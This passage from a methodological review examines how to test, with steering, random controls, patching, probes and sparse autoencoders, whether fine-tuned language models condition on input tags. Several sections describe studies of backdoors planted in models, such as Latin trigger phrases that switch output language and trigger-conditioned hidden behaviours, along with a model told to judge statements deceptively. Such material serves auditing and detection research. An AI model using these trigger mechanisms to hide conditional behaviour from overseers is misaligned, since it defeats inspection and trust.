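That is weaker than showing that the model normally uses it. A large α can push the state far outside the range found in ordinary text and still produce the desired words, often with less fluent writing. The layer also matters. At the last layer, ignoring normalisation, steering adds αU(μ₁ − μ₀) to the next-token scores, where U is the matrix that converts states into scores. If the model begins its answers differently under the two tags, steering at that layer will reproduce the difference almost automatically.

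Small values of α in the middle layers make a better test. The researcher should report results for a range of values and a measure of side effects.

### Comparing with random directions

Any sufficiently large change to a hidden state can alter the output, so the researcher needs to compare the effect of the targeted vector with that of random vectors of the same length. *Abstention Direction in Large Language Models* (2026) describes the usual method of generating random vectors, which is to draw every coordinate from a standard normal distribution and then scale the vector to length 1. In d dimensions, the cosine between such a vector and the targeted one has a standard deviation of about 1/√d, or 0.02 for Pythia. The random vectors are therefore nearly orthogonal to the target without further adjustment.

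Suppose the researcher tests n random vectors and k of them have at least as large an effect as the targeted one. If the target were just another random vector, it would be equally likely to take any place in the ranking of all n + 1, which gives

p = (k + 1) / (n + 1)

With 20 random vectors, as in Sahoo and colleagues' steering test, p cannot fall below 1/21, or about 0.048. If one random vector matches or beats the steering vector, p rises to 0.095. With 99 random vectors, the minimum p is 0.01. A researcher who tests three layers and divides the usual 0.05 threshold by three needs at least 59 random vectors for any layer to pass.

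In *Translating Inference-Time Control to Radiology Vision-Language Models* (2026), 20 random vectors greatly changed how well models classified chest X-rays. For one of the models, the effects of all three chosen steering vectors fell within or near the range of the random vectors' effects, so they may not have come from what the steering vectors represented.

*Narrative Lookahead in LLMs* (2026) found a smaller effect of this kind when steering a model's stories towards or away from "social" events. At the two highest strengths, its one random direction reduced such events by 6.6 and 7.8 percentage points compared with no steering. The targeted direction still differed from the random one by 18 to 34 points, with the intended sign each time. Comparing the targeted direction only with unsteered stories would have mixed its specific effect with the effect of steering at all. But one random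 direction shows little about how much the effects of random directions vary, and with only one, the p-value given by the formula cannot fall below 0.5.

Random control vectors can be made in other ways, each of which rules out a different explanation. *How Far Can You Steer?* (2026) compares difference-of-means vectors with three controls. The first matches only the vector's length. The second uses the same examples and procedure but shuffles the labels before computing the difference. The third adjusts each random vector until it changes the outputs on unrelated prompts by the same KL divergence as the real vector. This third control is the most demanding, because two vectors of the same length can disturb a model by very different amounts. The real vectors had a mean effect of 0.124 in the intended direction (95% confidence interval 0.105 to 0.144), while all three controls stayed near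 zero. Each control used only 20 vectors, and the study treats its comparisons with the controls' upper percentiles as descriptive.

*SteerCheck* (2026) adds a control that draws random vectors from the eight leading principal components, so that they lie where the states vary most. Another starts from the difference vector dᵢ = h(cᵢ, s₁) − h(cᵢ, s₀) for each pair of prompts and averages them after flipping signs at random:

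v = (1/n) Σᵢ εᵢ dᵢ, where each εᵢ is +1 or −1 with equal probability

Randomly flipping the signs of the difference vectors before averaging them suits crossed prompts, because each definition supplies one difference vector. However, *SteerCheck* warns that the resulting control vectors may still be related to the target. In the extreme case, the tag shifts all 200 definitions by the same vector, and every sign-flipped average is a multiple of that vector, typically about 7% as long. If these controls were rescaled to full length, half would be identical to the target and half would be its exact opposite, so the p-value would be about 0.5 even for a perfectly consistent effect. Not rescaling them avoids this problem, but then the test doesn't control for the size of the disturbance.

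The random vectors also need the same tuning as the target. In *Contextual Linear Activation Steering of Language Models* (2026), random directions rarely steered a model when the strength was fixed, but even a random direction or a single neuron in each block could steer effectively when the strength varied with the context. If a researcher tunes the layer and strength for the target but not for the controls, some of the target's advantage may come from the tuning.

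### What kind of change a prompt makes

Steering assumes that changing the tag moves every state by the same vector. *Decomposing how prompting steers behavior* (Cheng and Kriegeskorte, 2026) tested how far a single shift can explain the effect of changing a prompt. It used three language models (OPT-2.7B, Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B) on three text datasets, and three vision-language models (BLIP-2, LLaVA-OneVision-7B and Qwen3-VL-8B) on three image datasets. Each dataset had 1,000 to 1,920 items.

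The models read every item with different questions. For example, they read 1,920 short stories once with a question about the topic and once with a question about the emotion. Each story combined one of eight topics with one of eight emotions, so neither could serve as a proxy for the other. Cheng and Kriegeskorte fitted five kinds of map from the hidden states at the last token of prompt A to those at the last token of prompt B. Each kind in the table includes the ones above it as special cases.

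| Map | Formula for a state x | What it adds |
|---|---|---|
| Translation | x + b | The same shift for every item |
| Rigid, uniform scaling | b + c(x − a)Q | Rotation or reflection, and one overall scale |
| Rigid, axis-wise scaling | b + (x − a)QD | A separate scale for each axis |
| Affine | b + (x − a)M | Any linear mixing of dimensions |
| Nonlinear | b + g(x − a) | A small neural network, g |

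They scored each map f on held-out items by the share of the difference between the prompts that it explained:

R² = 1 − ‖X_B − f(X_A)‖² / ‖X_B − X_A‖²

where X_A and X_B contain the states under each prompt. Translation explained the largest share, especially in early layers. The affine step added the next largest amount on average, and the nonlinear step added little.

They then ran the model with prompt A on held-out items, replaced the last token's state at one layer with its mapped version, and let the model continue. To get an upper limit, they also patched in the item's actual state under prompt B, leaving the rest of the run unchanged.

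They used silhouette scores and RSA to test whether items with the same answer to prompt B clustered together in the resulting geometry. Translation leaves all distances between items unchanged, and uniform scaling multiplies them by the same factor, so neither of the first two maps can change the silhouette scores or the ranking of distances, however well it fits. Scaling the axes separately helped somewhat. The affine map was the first to come close to the geometry under prompt B. Going from the affine map to the nonlinear map helped less than going from axis-wise scaling to the affine map.

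Behaviour changed sooner, with translation alone making the models' answers considerably more suitable for prompt B. Each later map brought them closer to the upper limit. In one published example, LLaVA-OneVision saw photographs with the question "What is 2+2?", and the patched states came from a map to "How many people are in this image?" Translation changed the answer from "4" to "two" for six of seven images, including empty scenes and a group of five. The rigid map with uniform scaling produced "zero" or "0" for the empty scenes and "five" for the group. Translation had moved the model towards giving a count, but the right count required a change that depended on the image.

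A plot coloured by tag mainly shows the translation, because the gap between the two clouds is the difference between their means. The other changes rearrange the points within each cloud and can do so without changing the gap. If the same pattern holds for tags, the visible separation could explain a general change in behaviour without explaining how the tag affects the answer to a particular input.

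Cheng and Kriegeskorte changed the prompts but not the models' weights. For the tag test, s₀ and s₁ would replace prompts A and B. The researcher would fit the five maps separately in the base and fine-tuned models, then patch the mapped states into the model they came from. If translation recovered much more of the tag's effect on the output after fine-tuning than before, but did not do so for dummy tags, this would be evidence that fine-tuning had attached the behaviour to a uniform shift. If only the affine map recovered the effect, the model would have learned a response that depended on both the tag and the content.

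An affine map between states with 2,560 coordinates has more than six million parameters, so 200 definitions would be too few to estimate it well. Cheng and Kriegeskorte had more items but still used ridge regression and held-out scoring for the same reason. A researcher with few definitions should first reduce the states to fewer dimensions and check that the reduction keeps the tag's effect.

### Instructions in a base model and its tuned versions

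In *Patches of Nonlinearity*, Bigoulaeva, Rohweder and colleagues (2026) combined probing and patching to compare three versions of OLMo-2, each in sizes of 1 and 7 billion parameters: the base model, an SFT version and a DPO version. The SFT version is the base model after supervised fine-tuning on example answers. The DPO version is the SFT version after further training on pairs of better and worse answers (direct preference optimisation).

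The structural variable here is the instruction. Bigoulaeva and colleagues wrote two pairs of tasks that apply different instructions to the same words. In one pair, the model must give either an adjective's comparative form or its antonym. In the other, it must give either an animal's typical colour or whether the animal can fly. They added four tasks, such as counting objects and recognising sarcasm, from BigBench, a large collection of tests.

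To study the geometry, they had a language model rephrase each instruction in 200 ways and saved the hidden state at the last token of each version, before the tested model had seen the word to work on. The tasks formed clear clusters in two-dimensional LDA plots, although straight lines could not fully separate them. A linear probe on the states identified the task with over 98% accuracy in both the base model and the post-trained ones, so they conclude that post-training did not introduce the separation.

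The rephrasings of one instruction probably share words that identify the task, such as "antonym" or "opposite", so a classifier based on word counts might also do well. The probe's accuracy is therefore weak evidence that the states represent tasks abstractly. It is still good evidence that a model can have separate clusters for different instructions without instruction tuning.

The patching experiment tested whether the model can use these states. Bigoulaeva and colleagues gave the model only the query, preceded by a filler token, and replaced the filler's state with the saved state from the end of the instruction. They measured the change in the correct answer's reciprocal rank, which is 1 if the answer is the model's top prediction, 1/2 if it is second, and so on. The states carried usable information, and the largest improvements occurred at particular layers.

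Patching two layers at once often helped more than the two separate patches put together:

f(i and j) ≥ f(i) + f(j)

where f is the improvement. For the question of whether an animal can fly, layers 3 and 7 worked well together in a 1B model, but neither did much alone. They call this superadditivity and interpret it as a nonlinear interaction between the states at different layers.

The choice of measure could produce some of this effect. Suppose each patch alone raises the correct answer from rank 100 to rank 10, and both together raise it to rank 1. The separate gains are 0.09 each and the joint gain is 0.99, even though each patch improved the rank by a factor of ten. Bigoulaeva and colleagues found a similar pattern in the answer's raw score, which doesn't have this problem, so the measure is unlikely to explain the whole effect.

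Their significance tests add little. They cover only the ten best layer combinations for each task, and some of these pair a layer with itself, in which case the inequality has no clear meaning. The test statistics for these self-pairs are about as extreme as those for many of the real pairs.

A real interaction is plausible because the layers after a patch at layer 3 update the filler's state without access to the instruction. By layer 7, the state may have drifted from what the query's tokens would normally read, and a second patch restores it. Patching one layer at a time in the tag test could therefore miss states that the model uses, so it's worth patching pairs or short ranges of layers before concluding that a state has no effect.

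The patching results differed between the three versions. Patching was most effective at similar layers in the post-trained models, but at different layers in the base model. The effective layers were also more spread out in the post-trained models. Among the 7B models, patching helped the post-trained versions more than the base model. The differences were less consistent among the 1B models.

Bigoulaeva and colleagues argue from these results and a further analysis that a base model already forms the representation of an instruction, and that instruction tuning lets this representation select which later circuits process the query. The further analysis traces paths from the input tokens to the output. For each attention head at each position, it keeps only the links to the one, two or three tokens that receive the most attention, depending on the setting. It then counts how often each head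 lies on a path that favours the correct answer. The paths for different instructions went through nearly the same heads in early layers but different heads in later layers.

This evidence is suggestive, but it doesn't establish what instruction tuning added. The paper applies the path analysis only to the 1B models and doesn't intervene on the selected heads. The similarity scores in its main text compare two settings of the tracing method on the same task, not two instructions. In that comparison, the base model has the same pattern as the tuned models, with high agreement in the first two layers (0.91 for comparatives) and low agreement in the last two (0.24).

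A more direct test would combine the two models in one run. The researcher computes the base model's states for every token up to layer ℓ, adds the average difference between the two models' states to correct for the global shift, and runs the fine-tuned model's remaining layers on the result. If the output depends on the tag as strongly as in the fully fine-tuned model, the learned change is mostly in the later layers. If the dependence disappears, fine-tuning made a necessary change in the earlier layers. Repeating the test with the fine-tuned model's early layers and the base model's later ones would show whether the altered states are enough to produce the dependence without changes to the later layers.

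In Wu and Varshney's comparison, the base model already had the separation, so a reader who saw a plot of only the tuned model could have wrongly attributed it to instruction tuning. The opposite error, overlooking an effect of fine-tuning, is also possible. If fine-tuning mainly changes how later layers use an existing distinction, the separation at the plotted layer can stay the same while the model's behaviour changes a great deal. Δ could then be near zero even if the model had learned to condition strongly on input structure.

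### Features that detect, carry or change

Even when a trigger is perfectly recognisable in the hidden states, intervening on what recognises it may do nothing. Antoun, Kulumba and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Forensics*, studied this in the 1B and 8B Gaperon models with the planted Latin phrases. They used sparse autoencoders, small networks that learn to rebuild an activation x from a few vectors in a large dictionary:

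x̂ = b + Σⱼ fⱼ dⱼ

Each dⱼ is a fixed direction, and fⱼ is the strength of feature j. On any given input, most fⱼ are zero. The researchers trained separate autoencoders on attention module outputs, MLP outputs and the full hidden states.

First, they looked for features that were active at the last token of the trigger but not on ordinary text or on requests to translate into French or German. Comparing against translation requests excluded features that respond to the target language in general. They scored each feature by F1, which combines precision and recall and is 1 for perfect detection.

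They then set the strengths of the best features to zero in prompts with the trigger, and added individual features to prompts without it. The table gives the best results at layer 15 of the 8B model. Figures in the same row can come from different autoencoders.

| Language | Activations | Detection F1 | Switched language after adding a feature | Fall in switching after removing features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
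| French | Attention output | 1.00 | 2% | 2 points |
| French | MLP output | 1.00 | 2% | 2 points |
| French | Hidden state | 1.00 | 89% | 79 points |
| German | Attention output | 1.00 | 0% | 1 point |
| German | MLP output | 1.00 | 0% | 4 points |
| German | Hidden state | 1.00 | 0% | 92 points |

In these tests, the attention and MLP features detect the trigger but don't affect the output. Attention and MLPs may still play a part. By layer 15, earlier layers have already written information about the trigger into the hidden state, so deleting one module's contribution leaves most of that information in place.

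The model's German continuations depend on the German features in its hidden state. In one autoencoder, removing these features reduced the share of German continuations from 92% to zero. Adding one of them to an ordinary English prompt never produced German, which Antoun and colleagues link to the training data being less than 1% German. A single feature may not be enough to start a behaviour that the model performs less readily.

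Removing the French features, which encode the condition, reduced French continuations from 82% to 3%. Adding one of them produced French in 89% of prompts without a trigger. Both interventions are needed to show that the model relies on the features for the triggered behaviour and that the features can produce it by themselves.

The removal tests also show that an intervention can do damage. In two of the four autoencoders trained on hidden states at this layer, replacing the state with its reconstruction eliminated the French switch before the researchers removed any feature. They counted a removal only if at least half of the continuations still switched language after reconstruction. In the successful French example, removal left 89% of the continuations in English, so the model had mostly returned to normal. With another autoencoder, removal left 28% in French and 47% in English, and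 the language-identification program classified the remaining quarter as neither.

At the last layer, the best French feature was active on 95% of the prompts with the trigger, but only 19% of its activity was on such prompts. Adding the leading features produced French at most 3% of the time, and removing them changed the French rate from 71% to 77%. Antoun and colleagues interpret these features as traces of a language the model has already chosen. A plot of last-layer states could therefore show a clear difference even if changing those states has little effect on the behaviour.

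The developers planted these triggers during pre-training, so researchers can't check an earlier version of the models for the same features. Results were also less consistent in the 1B model than in the 8B model. The distinctions still apply to fine-tuned tags, because each rests on a test that a researcher could run on any model.

A feature can change the output without being part of the trigger's mechanism. Antoun and colleagues trained some autoencoders on text with the triggers removed, as an auditor who didn't know the phrases would have to. Adding one of the features from these autoencoders produced French for 91% of ordinary prompts, and adding another produced German for 93%. But reconstruction by these autoencoders reduced triggered switching to 16% for French and zero for German, so removing the features could not show whether the triggers depend on them. The features may just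 be general controls for the output language.

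## Reaching a verdict when the tests disagree

A tag can separate a model's hidden states clearly while hardly affecting its output, and a model can depend on a trigger that a probe fails to detect. Some of these mismatches reflect how the model works. Others arise because the researcher trained the probe on the wrong label or intervened at the wrong layer. The researcher has to work out which kind they have before reaching a verdict.

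### Separated but barely used

In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) gave Gemma-2-9B-Instruct factual statements and told it to judge them deceptively, answering only "True" or "False". At layer 20, the direction of an established truth probe separated true statements from false ones with an AUROC of 0.98. The model's answers distinguished them much less. It said "True" to 89% of 800 statements, and 40% of its answers were correct. If half the statements were true, it said "True" to about 79% of the true ones and 98% of the false ones.

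They then used a sparse autoencoder with 16,384 features to find out which parts of the probe's direction affect the answer. They ranked the features by how closely each feature's direction dᵢ matched the probe's direction w, using |w · dᵢ|. They also ranked them by how strongly a small change in each feature would alter the gap between the scores for "True" and "False". Only two features were in the top 16 of both rankings. The table shows what happened when they removed different parts of the hidden state. Each set of features contained 16.

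| Removed at layer 20 | Answers that flipped |
|---|---|
| The probe's whole direction | 18.1% |
| Features that contribute most to the probe's output | 17.6% |
| Features high in both rankings | 12.1% |
| Features best aligned with the probe | 6.1% |
| Random features | 0.8% |

The best-aligned features changed the probe's output about three times as much as the features high in both rankings, but flipped only half as many answers. Alignment alone is a poor way to select features because it ignores how active they are. Selecting features by their contribution to the probe's output, which takes activity into account, worked almost as well as removing the whole direction.

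The study is therefore weaker evidence of an unused separation than its title suggests. The model uses the probe's direction to some extent, and the results come from one layer of one model. The features high in both rankings also had a smaller advantage when Tiwari and colleagues ranked features on half of the statements and tested them on the other half. Removing those features then flipped 12.2% of answers, compared with 8.5% for features that only the probe ranked highly. In the tag test, finding no effect after removing a few features that matched the probe would not show that the model ignores the tag. Removing the whole difference between the group means is a better first test.

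The autoencoder also has to preserve the signal. In a check on Qwen3-8B, a probe for code that cheats on its tests lost 74% of its signal when the autoencoder reconstructed the hidden states. Removing 50 features flipped 32.7% of the probe's predictions on the reconstructed states but only 2.1% on the original ones. A null result from such features is therefore weak evidence about the model.

A vision model provides a clearer case of unused information. Huang and Chang (2025), in *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa*, fine-tuned a 12-layer vision transformer to count black shapes in an image. A vision transformer splits an image into square patches, treats each as a token, and adds another token called CLS. The classifier reads the answer from the final state of CLS. In the final layers, a probe could read the count with over 90% accuracy from the state of a patch containing a shape.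 Replacing that patch's state with one from an image with a different count did not change the model's answer.

The classifier reads only the CLS token, so the other tokens' final-layer states can't affect its output. Similarly, only the final-layer state of the last token in the prompt affects a language model's next token. A plot of the final-layer states of earlier words may therefore show perfect clusters by tag that have no effect on the next token.

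### Changed by training but not used

Fine-tuning can also make a model more sensitive to a trigger without giving the trigger any control over its behaviour. In *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses*, Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin (2026) planted several backdoors in Qwen3.5-4B, each a hidden behaviour that a trigger switches on, and compared methods for finding them from what fine-tuning had changed. One method examines the weight matrices that read from the hidden state and ranks every token in the vocabulary by how strongly its representation points in the directions these matrices learned to respond to.

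For some backdoors, the method ranked the trigger first or second. It ranked the trigger just as high in that backdoor's control model, which the researchers had trained on the same prompts, including the trigger, but with normal answers. Both models had learned to recognise the trigger, although only the backdoored model had learned to change its answers in response. This is direct evidence for using a control model with the same exposure to the tags, since comparing the two fine-tuned models only with the base model would have made them look alike.

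A researcher who looks only at ordinary text can make the opposite error. Petrowitsch and colleagues trained variants of the backdoored models with a penalty for departing from the base model on prompts without the trigger. The method from *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, which averages the change in hidden states over unrelated text, then ranked words related to the hidden behaviour much lower. The penalty removed most of the trace on ordinary text, but the trigger still worked. A model may therefore have learned to condition on the tag even if fine-tuning leaves its hidden states on untagged prompts almost unchanged.

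### Used but hard to read

In the middle layers of the counting model, the tests disagree in the opposite direction. Huang and Chang took an image with two shapes and made a copy without one of them. In the run with one shape, they replaced the remaining shape's hidden state with its state from the run with two. The model's answer changed from 1 to 2, even though the image still contained one shape and the patch looked the same in both images. Yet a probe on shape patches in these layers could identify the count only weakly.

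This is probably because attention had already brought information about the other shape into the patch. That information was incomplete. In an image reduced from three shapes to one, patching in the state of the remaining shape raised the answer to 2 but never to 3. Huang and Chang found the same general pattern in 20 pairs of images.

Part of the mismatch may come from the probe. It had to distinguish ten counts, using about 750 training images and states of 768 numbers, whereas each patching test only had to move the answer from one count to another. A probe trained only on images with one or two shapes might have done much better. Tests of a tag should use the same contrast in the probe and the patch, because otherwise a disagreement between them may only reflect that one task is harder than the other.

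A probe can also have the wrong label. In *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models*, Kulumba, Antoun and colleagues (2026) studied a Latin phrase that switched Gaperon-8B from English to French on 98.9% of prompts. They trained a probe at each of the model's 32 layers to tell French from English, using 30 sentences in both languages. The probes recognised ordinary French text at every layer, but after the trigger they classified the last token's state as English through most of the middle and later layers, and as French only at the end.

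The trigger's effect still depended on that token. The researchers replaced the token's state at a single layer with its state from a run that used common English words in place of the trigger. This removed about 95% of the preference for French words at each layer where they tried it. The result is automatic at the last layer but informative in the middle layers, because later attention modules could in principle have read the trigger again from its original position but apparently did not.

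Kulumba and colleagues suggest that the signal is orthogonal to the direction that distinguishes French from English. They could not confirm this because that direction was consistent across sentences only in the first six layers. They also replaced the whole hidden state, so their experiment doesn't show which direction carried the signal.

The signal was probably readable all along by a probe trained on a different label, since Antoun and colleagues' autoencoder features detected the same trigger perfectly at layer 15 of the same model. A probe for French detects the behaviour that the trigger causes, but the middle layers may represent only the trigger. Suppose a tag makes a model write formally. A probe trained on formal and casual text could miss the tag's effect until the last few layers, so the researcher should train probes on the tag itself as well as on the behaviour.

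Patching tests can also disagree because they use different replacements. To see when the trigger's information reached the last token, Kulumba and colleagues disrupted the trigger and then restored only that token's state. At layer 3, this recovered 1% of the effect when they had disrupted the trigger with random noise and 47% when they had used common words. The noise damaged the other trigger tokens so badly that later layers could not finish combining them. From layer 7 onwards, the two methods agreed to within about three percentage points. A patching result that appears with only one kind of replacement needs to be explained before it is treated as evidence that the model does or doesn't use a tag.

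### Readable before it has a causal effect

When researchers test several checkpoints from one training run, the separation may appear long before any intervention works. *Lagged Coupling* (Xun, 2026) looked for this delay in six Pythia models with 160 million to 12 billion parameters, using four kinds of task and eight checkpoints of each model, from step 1,000 to step 143,000 of pre-training. A probe could read the target variable with an AUROC of at least 0.990 at every checkpoint. Adding the probe's direction to the hidden state had no clear effect in 43 of the 48 combinations of model and checkpoint, moved the output the wrong way in four, and moved it the right way in one.

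Xun concludes that representations become readable before they become causal. The data support the first half of that claim much better than the second, because the direction hardly ever gained a causal effect. In the one case where it helped, at step 8,000 of the largest model, the effect was gone by step 16,000. An effect counted as significant if it was at least two standard deviations from the average for random directions. About two of the 48 results would pass that threshold by chance if the scores were normally distributed. The largest effect was 0.016 in the model's output scores, below the typical noise level of about 0.03 for the two largest models.

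Xun also reports that readability came first in all 11 cases that followed one developmental pattern. But Xun defines that pattern by the order of its milestones, so this result follows at least partly from the definition. A smaller replication on OLMo-2 gave results in the same direction, but Xun rates them as weak.

*How Does Controllability Emerge In Language Models During Pretraining?* (2025) reports that steering a model towards an emotion worked only at later checkpoints. Anger and fear became steerable earlier than surprise, disgust and sadness, and steering towards those last three remained weaker. The delay before a direction has an effect therefore varies between concepts, and it may also vary between tags. If a researcher plots a tag's hidden states at an early fine-tuning checkpoint, a swap test at that checkpoint could find no effect even if the same test finds a large one at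 the end of training.

An intervention may also fail because of where in the network it is applied. In *Stories in Space* (2026), steering one layer along a probe's direction did not change the model's behaviour. Probing the layers showed that this was because the added signal, though present at the steered layer, disappeared within a few layers. When the researchers steered a range of layers, the signal lasted until the output. Xun steered at a single point in the network, so some of Xun's null results could have the same cause.

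The counting model shows a similar delay across its layers. A probe could read the count from the CLS token with about 90% accuracy by the middle layers, but patching that token changed the answer only in the last ones. Huang and Chang suggest that attention was still writing new information into the token, which would overwrite the patched value, so the null result in the middle layers doesn't show that the information there was useless. Patching the CLS token together with the shape patches would help to show whether the information was useless or the patched value was overwritten.

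### One vector for every input

Fine-tuning can teach a model to respond to a trigger by adding the same vector to every input. This is the case most likely to mislead someone looking for new clusters, because the vector shifts triggered and ordinary inputs equally.

In *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning*, Wang, Engels and colleagues (2025) studied models that learn more from fine-tuning than the examples state. For instance, a model trained only to pick risky options may later describe itself as risk-seeking. They fine-tuned Gemma 3 12B with LoRA on one layer at a time and recorded the vector that the LoRA update added at each of 40 tokens, half from a training example and half from an unrelated passage about the Battle of Trafalgar. The cosine similarity between these vectors was almost always close to 1 in absolute value. A single fixed vector, either averaged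 from the LoRA update or trained directly, could often reproduce the behaviour.

Taking absolute values removes the sign, so the update could still have pushed some tokens one way and others the opposite way along the same line. The comparison also left out the only task with a trigger, where the model had to choose risky options when the trigger was present and safe ones otherwise.

For that task, they trained a steering vector and added it to the last token before the answer, whether or not the trigger was present. On new examples of the same kind, the model chose correctly almost 100% of the time. The model did badly on a different test, which asked whether it could report having such a trigger. LoRA failed that test too. The test measures the model's knowledge of its own behaviour, so failing it doesn't weaken the finding that one fixed vector can produce behaviour that depends on a trigger.

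#### How a fixed vector can have a conditional effect

Wang, Engels and colleagues propose an explanation based on attention. An attention head scores each earlier token by comparing that token's key with the current token's query. Leaving out normalisation and position, adding a vector v to the last token's state changes its score for token j as follows:

new score(j) = old score(j) + (W_Q v) · kⱼ / √d

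Here W_Q is the matrix that turns a state into a query, kⱼ is the key of token j, and d is the dimension of the keys. The added term is large only for tokens whose keys match W_Q v. If only the trigger's key matches, v makes the head attend to the trigger when it is present and copy information from it into the last token's state, but the head behaves as it would without v when the trigger is absent.

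As an invented example, suppose the last token attends equally to 20 earlier tokens, giving each 5% of its attention. If v raises the trigger's score by 5 and leaves the others unchanged, the trigger's share rises to

e⁵ / (e⁵ + 19) ≈ 89%

In a prompt without the trigger, every share stays at 5%.

Adding v shifts every state by the same amount at the layer and token where it enters, so the silhouette score and the accuracy of a newly trained probe stay the same there. The groups may separate further in later layers, after attention has acted on the shifted query, and the final states must differ because the outputs differ. So Δ could be zero at the layer that fine-tuning changed and positive several layers later.

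Centring makes this easy to miss because subtracting each model's mean state removes a shift that doesn't depend on the tag, and here that shift is all that fine-tuning changed at that layer. The researcher can test for this by adding the average shift to the base model's states and running the swap test. If the base model then responds to the tag as the fine-tuned model does, a fixed shift is enough to produce that response.

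The direct evidence for the attention explanation is limited. At every layer, Wang, Engels and colleagues replaced the last token's queries in the steered model with those from the base model, and the trigger stopped working. The changed queries are therefore necessary for the trigger to work, but the test doesn't show which attention heads or keys are involved, and the researchers describe it as preliminary.

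#### How much of fine-tuning is a fixed shift

Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *On Potentiality and Actuality Of Foundation Models*, tested the idea on a much larger scale, with 18 models and 26 benchmarks. They split what a LoRA update ΔW adds to each input into a shared part and a part that varies:

ΔW z(x) = ΔW μ + ΔW (z(x) − μ)

where z(x) is the state that the weight matrix receives for input x, and μ is its average. Across the 17 reasoning and knowledge tasks, keeping only the shared part preserved 85% of the gain from fine-tuning. They also trained a "shift adapter", a single vector per layer that the model adds to every input. Its mean accuracy was 0.746, compared with 0.745 for LoRA and 0.620 for the base model.

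The shared part of the change in hidden state is often sufficient for the gain, but it isn't always necessary. Removing it still left 61% of the gain, and two other ways of removing it left 75% and 84%, so the shared and input-specific parts can evidently produce much of the same gain. A shared direction can also arise without training. The average cosine similarity between each input's change in hidden state and the shared change was 0.91 for trained updates and 0.84 for updates with random weights. This would be expected if the states that go into the update have a large average in common.

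Gröger and colleagues also derive the general reason why a fixed shift can affect inputs differently. Let G be the rest of the network after the layer where the shift enters. For a small shift b, the change in the output is approximately

G(h(x) + b) − G(h(x)) ≈ J(h(x)) b

where J(h(x)) is the matrix of G's derivatives at the state h(x). The shift b is the same for every input, but J is not. Any difference in how two inputs respond therefore comes from the layers that fine-tuning left alone.

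The benchmarks included two arbitrary rules that the base model could not have learned already, a letter cipher and a lookup table. The shared part kept 74% of the gain on these, less than on the other kinds of behaviour. None of the 26 benchmarks made behaviour depend on a trigger, so the evidence for triggers comes mainly from the single task in Gemma. A researcher could extend this evidence by training a shift adapter on the tagged data. If the adapter produced as much learned conditioning as ordinary fine-tuning, the base model's own layers must be able to distinguish the tags and respond to them.

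Other evidence suggests that "fixed" shouldn't be taken too literally. *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) compared original models with versions fine-tuned to hide a secret word. Fine-tuning had moved their hidden states three to five times further on prompts about the secret-word game than on neutral prompts. If one tag always appears with the fine-tuning topic, the states under that tag may shift further because of the topic, and the tags will seem to have moved apart.

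### From results to claims

The table lists the strongest claim that each pattern of results supports. These claims assume crossed prompts, and an effect counts only if it exceeds that of its control. The controls are dummy tags for separation and swapping, and matched random vectors for interventions. "Growth" means the separation increased from the base model to the fine-tuned one, as measured by Δ.

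| Separation by tag | Growth | Swapping the tag | Intervening on the tag's states | Strongest claim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | No | No effect | No effect | The states encode the tag, and the tests found no sign that the model uses it. |
| Yes | Yes | No effect | No effect | Fine-tuning changed how the states encode the tag, and the tests found no sign that the model uses it. |
| Yes | No | Same effect as in the base model | Effect | The model uses the tag, but it already did so before fine-tuning. |
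| Yes | No | Larger effect than in the base model | Effect | The model learned to condition on the tag, probably by using an existing distinction differently. |
| Yes | Yes | Larger effect than in the base model | No effect | The model learned to condition on the tag, possibly through other states than the ones tested. |
| Yes | Yes | Larger effect than in the base model | Effect | The model learned to condition on the tag, and the tested states carry at least part of the effect. |
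| No | No | Larger effect than in the base model | No effect | The model learned to condition on the tag, and the analysis of hidden states missed how. |
| Yes | Yes or no | No effect | Effect | Changing the states can alter the output, but changing the tag does not. |

The swap test result determines the verdict on whether the model conditions on the tag, whatever the hidden states show. Hidden states can help explain that result, for example by suggesting that fine-tuning changed how later layers use an instruction, as Bigoulaeva and colleagues propose for instruction tuning.

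"No effect" should mean that the researcher has ruled out an effect large enough to matter. If swapping the tag changes none of 200 independent answers, the true rate could still be as high as about 1.5%, using the usual 95% limit of 3/n. If it changes none of 20, the rate could be as high as around 14%. The claim also applies only to content like that in the test. A model that responds to the tag in cookery questions may show no effect in a test about history.

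If intervening on the hidden states changes the model's output but swapping the tag in the input does not, the intervention is the first thing to doubt, because it may have put the model in a state that never occurs in a normal run.

### A worked case: tag or topic

All the numbers in this case are invented. A researcher fine-tunes a model to give its replies in one of two formats, numbered steps after tag A and plain paragraphs after tag B. In the training data, 95% of code questions have tag A, and 95% of other questions have tag B. Afterwards, the researcher obtains these results:

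| Test | Result |
|---|---|
| Silhouette score by tag, prompts like the training data | 0.41 |
| Silhouette score by tag, crossed prompts | 0.06 |
| Silhouette score by topic, crossed prompts | 0.38 |
| Accuracy of a tag probe, fine-tuned model | 97% |
| Accuracy of a tag probe, base model | 96% |
| Replies that change format when the tag changes | 9% |
| Replies that change format when the topic changes | 78% |
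| Replies that change format after patching in the other tag's state | 8% |
| Replies that change format after adding random vectors of the same size | 6% |

The score of 0.41 is weak evidence that the model has learned the tags, because almost every prompt with tag A in that test was about code, so clusters by topic would look like clusters by tag. On the crossed prompts, which separate topic from tag, the score by tag falls almost to zero while the score by topic stays close to 0.41.

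The probe shows that the states encode the tag, but they did so nearly as well before fine-tuning. The difference of one percentage point is about the size of the sampling error with 400 test states. Since both accuracies are close to 100%, the researcher should also compute Δ from the gap between the groups relative to their spread.

Changing the tag alters the format in 9% of cases, and changing the topic alters it almost nine times as often. The 9% may overstate the tag's influence. If swapping two dummy tags changed the format in 7% of cases, only two percentage points would be specific to the trained tags. The researcher also needs to measure the base model's rate before attributing any of the effect to fine-tuning.

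Patching gives no evidence that the model uses the tag's state. Patching in that state changes the format in 8% of cases, and patching in random vectors changes it in 6%. With 200 questions in each test, the difference is four replies, well within the range of chance. Dividing 8% by the tag's 9% effect doesn't show that the state carries 89% of that effect, because the same calculation would give 67% for random vectors.

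The model therefore encodes the tag but relies on the topic to choose the format. "Topic" here includes anything that changed along with it, such as code snippets or technical words. The tag could still matter when the topic is unclear. For example, "How do I sort a list of names?" could be about programming or about sorting by hand. The researcher should run the tag swap on a separate set of such questions before concluding that the model ignores the tag altogether.

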